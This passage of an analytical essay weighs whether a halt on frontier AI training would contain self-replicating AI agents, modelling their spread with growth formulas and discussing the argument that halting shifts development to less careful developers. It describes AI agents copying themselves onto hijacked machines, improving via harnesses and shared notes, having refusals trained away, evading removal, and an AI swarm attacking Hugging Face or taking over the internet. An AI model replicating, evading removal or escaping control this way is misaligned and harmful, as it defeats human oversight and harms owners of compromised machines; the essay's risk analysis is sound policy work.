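1. Replicating takes only modest ability, perhaps less than any limit that a halt would set for the strongest models.
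2. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has already released.
3. An existing model can become a better replicator through better harnesses, notes passed between copies, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and selection among copies.
4. Copies on scattered machines answer to no company, so refusals, rate limits and account bans do not reach them.
5. Spread depends on the number of copies and the machines open to them, and not only on the skill of each copy.

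Different people have argued for different premises, mostly in work about computer worms, open models or evolution rather than about a halt.

### Why modest ability may be enough

The prototype worm that Clark described ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that the strongest models need too much hardware to travel inside malware. They think smaller models already make good enough decisions and mainly lack technical knowledge, which the harness can supply. Other researchers had dismissed these models as too weak to be dangerous inside malware.

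Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, put the threshold for replication even lower in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their experiments suggest that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer may be months away from replicating across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of the leading models. A halt that applied only to training models near that size would not affect a model less than a hundredth as big.

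Zhou and Freeman's forecast assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate, so a halt that also covered small models might stop it from coming true. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step of their end-to-end test. Even then, it was installing a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments. The targets were also easy. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that they did not require a password.

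There is also a mathematical reason why modest ability might do. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population in which each agent repeatedly tries to set up more agents. An attempt takes a time τ and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the same time. Its expected size is then

N(t) = N₀ · e^((κq − μ)t/τ)

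This is the growth formula from the Morris worm discussion, with the copying rate split into its parts. The population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds one agent and the population loses 5 percent per round of attempts, agents that fail in 94 percent of attempts will still spread.

Sceptics argue that an agent in hiding has to be very reliable, because one mistake might expose it. By this formula, a population can survive many mistakes that don't get agents caught. But if every failed attempt led to the agent's removal, μ would be at least 1 − *q*, and agents would have to succeed more than half the time. The ability needed to replicate therefore depends a lot on how alert the defenders are.

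### Weights that nobody can recall

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a forum post, argues that loss of control is at least as serious a risk with open models as inside AI companies, and far harder to mitigate. A company can delete a closed model, but it can't delete the copies of an open one that people have saved. A replicating agent could therefore keep using released models after a halt on training. More capable open models might even become available after the halt, because developers could still publish models they had trained before it, unless the agreement forbade this.

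Removing a model's weights from public download sites would hinder replication somewhat. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues reported at Palisade Research, the agents sent the weights directly from one machine to the next. In a few, they downloaded them from the model-hosting site Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. If there were no public source, every copy would have to send the full weights itself, which is slower in some settings and easier to notice, but agents that have their own weights could still do so.

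### Better replicators without better models

People could go on improving harnesses for as long as a halt on model progress lasted. Clark summed up the worm study as showing that open weights and a well-designed harness are enough for a self-sufficient virus. An agent could also keep gaining knowledge during a halt, because it can find information that its model never saw in training. Guan and colleagues' worm could read published security warnings, which let it exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training data ended.

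Copies can also teach each other. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, the success rate on a set-up task rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it can cost far less than training a new model. A commenter on the open-models post gave the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By early 2025, people could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, using only about a thousand worked examples. Nobody could have done this when the model came out. The commenter concluded that released weights can contain unused abilities, possibly for a long time, until somebody works out how to bring them out.

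That example partly supports a halt. The commenter expected people to draw out these abilities after the leading models had acquired them, and stronger models are a good source of worked examples for weaker ones. If the leading models stopped improving, weaker models would have less to learn from them. The gains from better harnesses probably have a limit too. A harness can supply a missing fact, but it is much less clear that it can make up for poor judgement.

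### Selection among copies

Copies might also improve without anyone intending it, as Segerie argued in 2024. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the standard conditions for natural selection to AI agents in general. The members of a population must differ (variation), they must pass on their differences (inheritance), and the differences must affect how well they survive or multiply (differential fitness).

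Copying a model's weights exactly introduces no variation, so any variation has to come from the harness, the notes, the instructions or fine-tuning. A copy passes on whatever files it sends to the next machine. In Palisade's three-hop chain across several countries, each agent forwarded the original instructions unchanged, so selection had no variation in the instructions to act on. The agents set up their copies differently, but those differences would affect selection only if the copies passed them on.

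A made-up example shows what selection could do where the conditions hold. Suppose every copy makes 0.25 new copies a day and defenders remove 20 percent of ordinary copies each day. One copy in 10,000 has a change in its harness that halves its removal rate. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 92 days, or after about 46 days if one copy in 100 has the change at the start. Once they make up nearly the whole population, it doubles in less than 5 days instead of 14, with no change to the model.

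Selection is slow in this example because the useful change starts out rare. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove more generally that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare enough at the start. Populations adapt faster when individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, which Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian evolution. If learning is effective enough, populations adapt faster still when individuals also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Passing notes between copies is Lamarckian in this sense, so replicating agents would not have to wait for useful changes to arise by chance.

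But agents that direct their own improvement can also go wrong. Lo and Zhao show that if agents test their variants against the wrong measure, testing more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. For instance, agents that judged a harness only by how fast it made copies might settle on a way of copying that defenders notice immediately. Selection would eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly.

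Selection also takes many generations, and the prototype worm reached at most seven in a week. A shrinking population may die out before a useful change appears. Segerie's argument is therefore more convincing for a population that has already survived for months than for the first few loose agents.

### Copies that answer to no company

Guan and colleagues call refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm because it does not depend on any AI company's service. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warns more broadly in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". In the same article, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objects that researchers have been testing in very weakly defended environments, and that even moderate monitoring might make the results look far less scary.

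The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes a position between the two. It says the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a minor annoyance to costly cyberattacks, but may be especially difficult to reverse.

Unlike rate limits and account bans, some refusals are copied with the model, because safety training builds them into its weights. The mid-sized model in Palisade's tests refused in 77 of 124 attempts at the first hop. A population that refused that often would spread more slowly. However, whoever launches the agents can train the refusals away first, and selection would favour any copies that refused less.

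This premise does not cover persona replicators that still depend on a commercial provider. The prototype worm also spread to machines without GPUs, which had to send their requests to an infected machine that had one. Switching off the machine with the GPU could therefore leave the others without access to a model. Even when no company controls the model, someone owns the computer it runs on.

### How numbers and machines determine spread

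If *b* is again the number of new copies per copy per day, and *d* the share of the population removed per day, the doubling time in days is

ln 2 / (b − d)

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. If it takes three days and nobody is removing copies yet, *b* is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 a day. In thirty days the population doubles ten times, so 10 copies become 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240.

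If defenders remove copies at a daily rate *d*, a copy lasts 1/*d* days on average. The population grows only if the average copy makes more than one new copy before defenders remove it. At 0.23 new copies a day, the population therefore grows if copies last more than about 4.3 days on average and shrinks if they last less. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 10 days for the median time organisations took to detect an intruder. If copies lasted 10 days on average, the population would double every 5.3 days, and 10 copies would become about 500 in a month.

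The copying step can be much faster than this. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, so if copying were the only delay, a population could double in an hour or less. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

The supply of such machines also sets a ceiling. As they run out, each copy takes longer to find the next one. A common way to write this is

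dN/dt = b · N · (1 − N/K) − d · N

where *K* is the number of copies that all the open machines could hold. When N is small, growth is almost the same as it would be without a ceiling. Later, growth slows, and the population levels off at K(1 − d/b). A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* predicted something similar for persona replicators, expecting them to fill any niche that can support a few of them right up to its capacity.

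华尔街见闻 reports an estimate of that capacity for household devices. A network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf had more than 2 million members at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Zhou and Freeman needed 15 TV boxes to run one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model, so 2 million devices could hold about 133,000 copies. With *b* at 0.23 and an average life of 10 days, the population would level off at about 75,000. But the researchers estimate that all 133,000 copies together would have the computing power of only about 40 H100s, far below the 10,000 that METR used as its mark for a dangerously large population. Each copy would produce only about 0.4 tokens (word fragments) a second. A population could therefore be enormous and very tedious to remove, but unable to do much.

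The calculations so far treat each copy as working alone. Crawley and Tanaka also consider agents that pool their efforts, so the chance of a successful attempt rises with group size. A small group may then die out while a larger group of identical agents grows, a pattern ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

To put invented numbers into their model, suppose that a single agent succeeds 5 percent of the time and that each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 7 percent. A success doubles the population, and 30 percent of the agents disappear during each attempt. The group then needs a 30 percent chance of success to maintain its size, which it reaches at about 21 agents. A group of 10 would shrink and a group of 50 would grow, and a halt on training would not stop anyone from launching the larger group.

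A stronger model would still lower the critical size, to about 12 if it raised the lone agent's chance of success to 10 percent. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy model, and it favours the agents by assuming that machines stay plentiful and that a bigger group is no easier to detect.

### What a halt would change

| Quantity | What a halt leaves alone | What a halt limits |
|---|---|---|
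| Copies at the start (N₀) | Agents already loose, and new launches of existing models | Launches of stronger models |
| Copies made (b) | Gains from harnesses, notes, fine-tuning and larger groups | Faster break-ins and set-up by stronger models |
| Share removed (d) | Work by security teams, police and device owners | Better evasion by stronger agents, but also better AI for defenders |
| Room for copies (K) | Badly protected machines that existing models can already use | Access to better-protected machines, and capable models small enough for cheaper ones |
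| Harm per copy | Whatever existing models can do | Whatever only stronger models could do |

The left-hand column lists the reasons a halt may not be enough. The right-hand column shows that a halt would still have some effect, and none of the five premises contradicts this.

Suppose that agents built on existing models each make 0.08 copies a day on average and defenders remove 10 percent of the agents a day. The population halves about every five weeks. During a halt, someone writes a better harness that raises the copying rate by 30 percent, to 0.104. The population then starts to grow, so the halt has failed to contain it. But 10 agents would become only about 43 in a year, which would give defenders plenty of time to respond. If a stronger model raised the rate to 0.3 copies a day, the same 10 agents would become 10,000 in about five weeks. In this example, a halt that prevents the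 stronger model is very useful even though it does not contain agents built on existing models.

The argument is stronger if existing public models can already spread faster than defenders remove them. In that case, a halt would come too late to prevent growth. It could still limit how capable the replicators become, because they would have no stronger open-weight model to install.

Showing that a halt would achieve nothing would require a sixth premise, that loose copies could improve themselves about as much as AI companies would have improved their models. Ngo doubted this in 2024 because rogue agents would have so much less computing power than the companies. A population with the equivalent of 40 H100s would be very poorly equipped to improve itself that much.

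## The view that a halt would move development to less careful actors

Some people who would welcome slower AI progress still oppose a unilateral halt because they expect the lead to pass to developers who take fewer precautions. Nora Belrose made this kind of argument in a 2023 essay against a pause, and Anthropic has since built it into its safety policy.

The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the view that a halt would move development to less careful actors as Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The rewrite dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that responsible developers who paused "would lose their ability to do safety research".

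Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the same case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They think an effective slowdown would probably be good but could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". They write that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they want.

The argument assumes that the developers who would halt are more careful than the rest, and that the rest would carry on, soon catch up, and then take fewer precautions or publish their weights. If all of this is right, a halt would leave both the leading models and the models that replicating agents can run on less well controlled than before.

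### Who would stop and who would carry on

A company that halts voluntarily gives up revenue to reduce a risk, so it is probably more careful than rivals that continue. That reasoning doesn't apply to a government-imposed halt, because a law stops careful and careless companies in the country alike. Such a halt would move development to less careful actors only if that country's developers are, on the whole, more careful than those abroad.

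For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, seven experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic came first in five of six areas, although the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements". Its overall grade was only a C+, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳 榜首Anthropic评级仅C+* (2026). If Anthropic halted alone, the lead would therefore pass to a company with a lower grade, though Anthropic's own standard is not very high. The index also gives a lot of weight to transparency, safety frameworks and governance, and a company can do well on those and still lose control of an agent.

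If some developers halted, others would plausibly carry on. Favaro and Clark point out that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Governments have also been reluctant to stop developers who publish weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Some of these developers could still run out of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term prospects of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to attract further investment. But a halt would probably help these developers earn revenue, because customers of the halted companies would have a good reason to switch once a follower had the best model on the market.

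Which developers would move ahead depends on which ones halt. If one leading company stopped, its nearest rivals would be other companies that keep their weights private. On an index that Mozilla cites, the top four models on 1 September 2026 were all closed and the next four were all open. If every leading closed developer stopped, the lead would pass to developers who publish their weights, the strongest of which are Chinese. The second case matters more for replication because an agent can copy open weights without stealing them.

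### How soon followers would draw level

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between open-weight releases and shrinks when a new one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November.

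The overall gap doesn't seem to be closing. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

The measured gap is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures are probably a better guide to replication than the overall ones, because an agent that can't break into machines has to pay to use them.

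Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, since developers can train on similar questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Suppose that all the closed developers halted on 3 December 2026 with a lead of *G*, and that open-weight developers then advanced at *r* times the pace the leaders had kept up. The followers would draw level after a time

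T = G / r

| Size of the lead | Followers level at an unchanged pace (r = 1) | Followers level at half the pace (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (best open-weight model, overall) | 6 March 2027 | 7 June 2027 |
| 177 days (best American open-weight model) | 29 May 2027 | 22 November 2027 |
| 6–7 months (cybersecurity) | June to July 2027 | December 2027 to February 2028 |
| 8–10 months (private benchmarks) | August to October 2027 | April to August 2028 |

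On any of these figures, a two-year halt would eliminate the leaders' lead. If the closed developers stopped for only a month and the followers kept their pace, the leaders would stay ahead, with the 93-day gap shrinking to about 63 days. The displacement argument is therefore much stronger against long or indefinite halts than against brief ones.

Open models might catch up sooner than their current lag suggests. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 of a doubling. If closed models stopped improving, open models would close that gap in about 3.1 months (0.8 × 3.9), rather than the 4.4 months by which they currently trail.

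China's smaller share of computing power is a good reason to expect slower progress there if American companies halted. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders despite this seven-to-one disadvantage, partly because they could learn from the leaders. But if American companies stopped buying chips for training, some of those chips might go to developers elsewhere, unless export rules prevented it.

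Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that developers behind the leaders can catch up quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a UK–US study in July 2026 gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 percent on cyberattack tests, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. The same month, AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in the spring. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Anthropic already had a stronger model, so Moonshot was still about five months behind the leaders when it published K3.1 Pro's weights.

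### When replicating agents could use the models

A developer can catch up by building a model that is far too big for most replicating agents to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", which suggests about 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 6 terabytes. Wijk's set-up used 160 H100s for a 10-terabyte model, and the same ratio gives 96 H100s for this one. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve that number, but 48 data-centre GPUs are still much harder to hijack or rent unnoticed than one or two.

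Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs match the performance of the leading models within a year. If that still holds, such models would match the best closed models of December 2026 by the end of 2027. If developers behind the frontier progressed at half their usual pace, this might take until the end of 2028.

The price of a given ability falls as well. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These are list prices, and actual computing costs may differ, but a replicating agent that has to pay for its own hardware would benefit even if the difference were a tenth as large.

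### Whether displacement would give replicators better models

If open-weight models caught up with the leading closed models after a halt, that alone would not make replicating agents more dangerous, because open-weight models would have reached the same level without a halt. The table below shows where each side would be after a year. Progress is measured in months at the leaders' 2026 pace, starting from the best closed model of 3 December 2026, and open-weight models are assumed to start three months behind.

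| What happens | Best closed model after a year | Best open-weight model after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody halts | +12 | +9 |
| Closed developers halt, followers keep their pace | 0 | +9 |
| Closed developers halt, followers slow to half | 0 | +3 |
| Closed developers halt, followers speed up by a quarter | 0 | +12 |

If the followers kept their pace during a halt, replicating agents would have the same open-weight models to run on as they would have had without it, and worse ones if the followers slowed down. The agents would get better models only if the followers sped up, for example because customers, investors and researchers moved to them from the halted companies. If the followers sped up by a quarter, the best open-weight model would be as capable as the best closed one would have been without the halt.

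The displacement argument is stronger when it concerns which models first gain a dangerous ability. At present these are usually closed models, and AISI describes the gap before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. If only open-weight developers were still advancing, the first model with a new dangerous ability might be one that anyone could download on the day it appeared, and defenders would lose that preparation time.

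That assumes the new leaders would go on publishing their weights, which is far from certain. On AISI's tests, which go back to 2023, the most capable models have always been closed, so there is no record of how an open-weight developer behaves when it has the world's best model. It could charge much more for access than it can now, but it would lose that extra revenue if it published the weights. If it kept them private, replicating agents would be worse off than if nobody had halted, unless someone stole the weights, which a careless developer might make fairly easy.

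### Whether the followers are less careful

Chinese developers publish much less about safety testing than one would want from companies about to lead the field. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The count also includes releases from as early as 2021, when few models anywhere could have done much harm.

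As a safety precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. AISI recorded no refusals when it tested the model.

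Developers in the United States face some outside checks that open-weight developers mostly avoid. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5 because of its cyber abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since November, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models does not cover open ones.

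These facts support the premise, but they don't justify simply ranking countries by how careful they are. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. OpenAI is one of the companies that avoiding a halt is supposed to keep in the lead, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

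The stronger evidence for worse control comes from open release itself, no matter how thoroughly the developer tests a model first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests. The testers access closed models through the companies' own services, but run open-weight models locally without safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), because a motivated user could do the same.

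Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that open models also help defenders. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, even if the model turns out to help attackers more than defenders.

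### Followers that learn from leaders

A halt by the leading developers would also slow their followers if the followers depend on the leaders' models. They can do so through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models more than 150 million times, according to Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But if the accusation is even roughly right, it weakens the claim that others would continue at full speed if Anthropic stopped.

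The usual reply is that a halt on training would leave existing models available. Followers could keep distilling them until they caught up, and would run short of things to learn only after that. In the earlier example, they might keep their full pace for three months and then slow to half. They would end the year at +4.5, well ahead of the halted leaders but far below the +9 they would have reached without a halt. The objection therefore does little to show that followers would not catch up, though it gives a much stronger reason to doubt that they would then race ahead.

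A company that halted development could also make distillation harder by limiting access to its best model. That would cost it revenue on top of what it lost by halting, so a company acting alone might be unwilling.

Followers' dependence on the leaders is also a problem for those who favor continuing development. A careful company that continues helps its followers improve, and with a gap of three months, its new capabilities reach the public soon after it starts selling them. Anyone who argues for continuing has to explain what the lead is for. Anthropic's answer is safety research and public benefit, and the lead also gives defenders a few months to prepare. The company has to weigh these real benefits against its own contribution to the models that replicating agents will eventually run.

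### An argument that every competitor can use

Any developer can describe itself as careful and its rivals as reckless. If all of them reason this way, nobody stops, even though they can't all be the most careful. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe depends as follows on what a careful developer and its less careful rival do:

| | Rival carries on | Rival halts |
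|---|---|---|
| Careful developer carries on | 10% | 6% |
| Careful developer halts | 12% | 2% |

The careful developer should carry on if the rival carries on, because that does less harm, and halt if the rival halts. On the same figures, the rival should halt whatever the careful developer does. But if the rival believes that it is the careful one, it will put itself in the careful developer's position in the table and wait for someone else to stop. Two developers who sincerely want to reduce the risk can then end up with a risk of 10 percent when they could have had 2 percent.

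One of the two developers is right about its position, so the displacement argument may still be true, but outsiders should want more than a developer's own word. Anthropic's policy has some safeguards against using the argument too freely. Its board and an independent trust must both approve any decision that relies heavily on the claim that the company's models add little to a risk that others already create. The company must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. But these checks are all part of Anthropic's own governance, and a rival could set up similar ones and reach the opposite conclusion about who is careful.

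The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, it promises to delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

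Neither promise covers the case the displacement argument is about, where at least one close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but doesn't commit to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz approved of another writer's description of the change, that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause". He thought admitting this was better than keeping the promise only on paper, but he still wanted the company held to account for breaking it.

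### Halting alone and halting together

The best-known proponents of the displacement argument accept that it does not apply to a coordinated halt. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way outsiders could verify. A coordinated halt corresponds to the drop from 10 percent to 2 percent in the table of invented risk figures.

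A halt could cover several companies without covering the whole world. The more leading developers join, the further behind the best remaining outsider is. If a single company halts, a close rival might overtake it within weeks. If all the closed developers halt, the open-weight developers would need about three months to catch up at their present pace. Persuading Moonshot to join as well would gain more time, because the next-best outsider would take longer to catch up.

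## The view that a halt is still worth having

A halt could fail to contain replicating agents and still prevent most of the harm they might do. A population running on today's open-weight models might be expensive and very hard to get rid of, but one running on a much stronger model could also cause a catastrophe. Supporters of a halt want to keep that stronger model from existing until people know how to control it. Most of them worry mainly about superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, and would want a halt even if no agent could copy itself.

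### What a halt would still prevent

A halt would leave loose agents with no stronger model to install, as long as developers also held back any they had already trained. It would also lower the chance that a very capable model gets loose. If AI companies trained four stronger models a year, and each had a 3 percent chance of theft or escape, the chance that at least one got loose over two years would be 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 percent. A two-year halt would remove that risk while it lasted, though older models could still leak.

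In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents, if it were as misaligned as OpenAI's, could do far more damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months (March 2027 at the earliest), such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

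Amodei wants developers to slow down rather than halt, but wants the extra time for much the same reasons. In 2023 a pause made little sense to Amodei because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei believes that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

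Defenders could also benefit from a halt. In their June 2026 essay for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The bottleneck is now patching flaws rather than finding them. Defenders with a backlog like that probably need time more than they need a better model to find more flaws.

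A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the time gained by a halt could matter. Each loose copy makes 0.15 new copies a day, defenders remove 10 percent of copies a day, and the copying rate is proportional to the number of badly protected machines. If owners secure 5 percent of those machines each month and no stronger model finds new ways in, the copying rate falls below the removal rate after about eight months. Ten copies would have become about 2,700 by then, and their number would start to fall. If stronger models opened up new machines as fast as owners secured the old ones, the ten copies would become about 1.6 million in eight months, assuming there were enough machines to hold them. The calculation leaves out the better defensive AI that a halt would delay.

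### Who wants a halt, and what kind

Favaro and Clark want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that institutions and alignment research can keep up, though they don't ask for a halt now. A pause would have to include several well-funded developers in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions. The developers would also have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

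The following month, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

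A much larger group wants a ban. The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed within weeks, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not another call for a temporary pause like the one in 2023, when the institute asked developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Campaign groups such as PauseAI still want a pause, but through an international treaty and with no fixed end date. The statement's proposed ban targets superintelligence, so it wouldn't cover a replicating agent of modest ability.

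The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI. They admit that the political will for the plan doesn't exist yet, and that it would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

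In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors recommended something less strict, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly and openly instead of racing in secret (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo wanted the companies to be transparent about everything except their weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

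Amodei has since moved further from those who want a halt. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes laws that would require testing and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the design of its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's idea of good practice was still "woefully inadequate", and agreed with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

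### When each side would rather stop

Whether two sides can agree to stop depends on how much each would gain by carrying on alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, but both are worse off if both continue than if both stop.

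The table gives invented payoffs for one of two equal sides, which could be companies or countries. Each side loses 100 points if a catastrophe happens. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both sides continue, 8 percent if only one does and 2 percent if neither does. A side that stops alone loses another 5 points by falling behind, and a side that continues alone gains either 3 or 9 points.

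| This side's choice | Other side continues | Other side stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −13 | −2 |
| Continue, with a prize of 3 | −10 | −5 |
| Continue, with a prize of 9 | −10 | +1 |

When the prize is 3, each side does best by doing the same as the other. Agreement is possible but needs trust, because stopping is better only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to stop too. When the prize is 9, continuing is better whatever the other side does, so two sensible sides both continue and get −10 each, when they could have had −2 each by stopping. The change happens at a prize of 6 points, which is the expected harm a side avoids by joining the other's halt.

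Inspections can rescue an agreement even when the prize is large. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat before it gains anything. The other side then resumes development, which leaves both at −10. With a prize of 9, the average payoff from cheating is

1 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 1 − 11q

Stopping honestly scores −2, so cheating is the worse choice if *q*, the chance of being caught, is above 3/11, or about 27 percent. That is fairly easy to meet, but if the prize were 30 points, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 75 percent of the time. Favaro and Clark think the temptation to cheat would be enormous, so the higher figure may be closer to reality.

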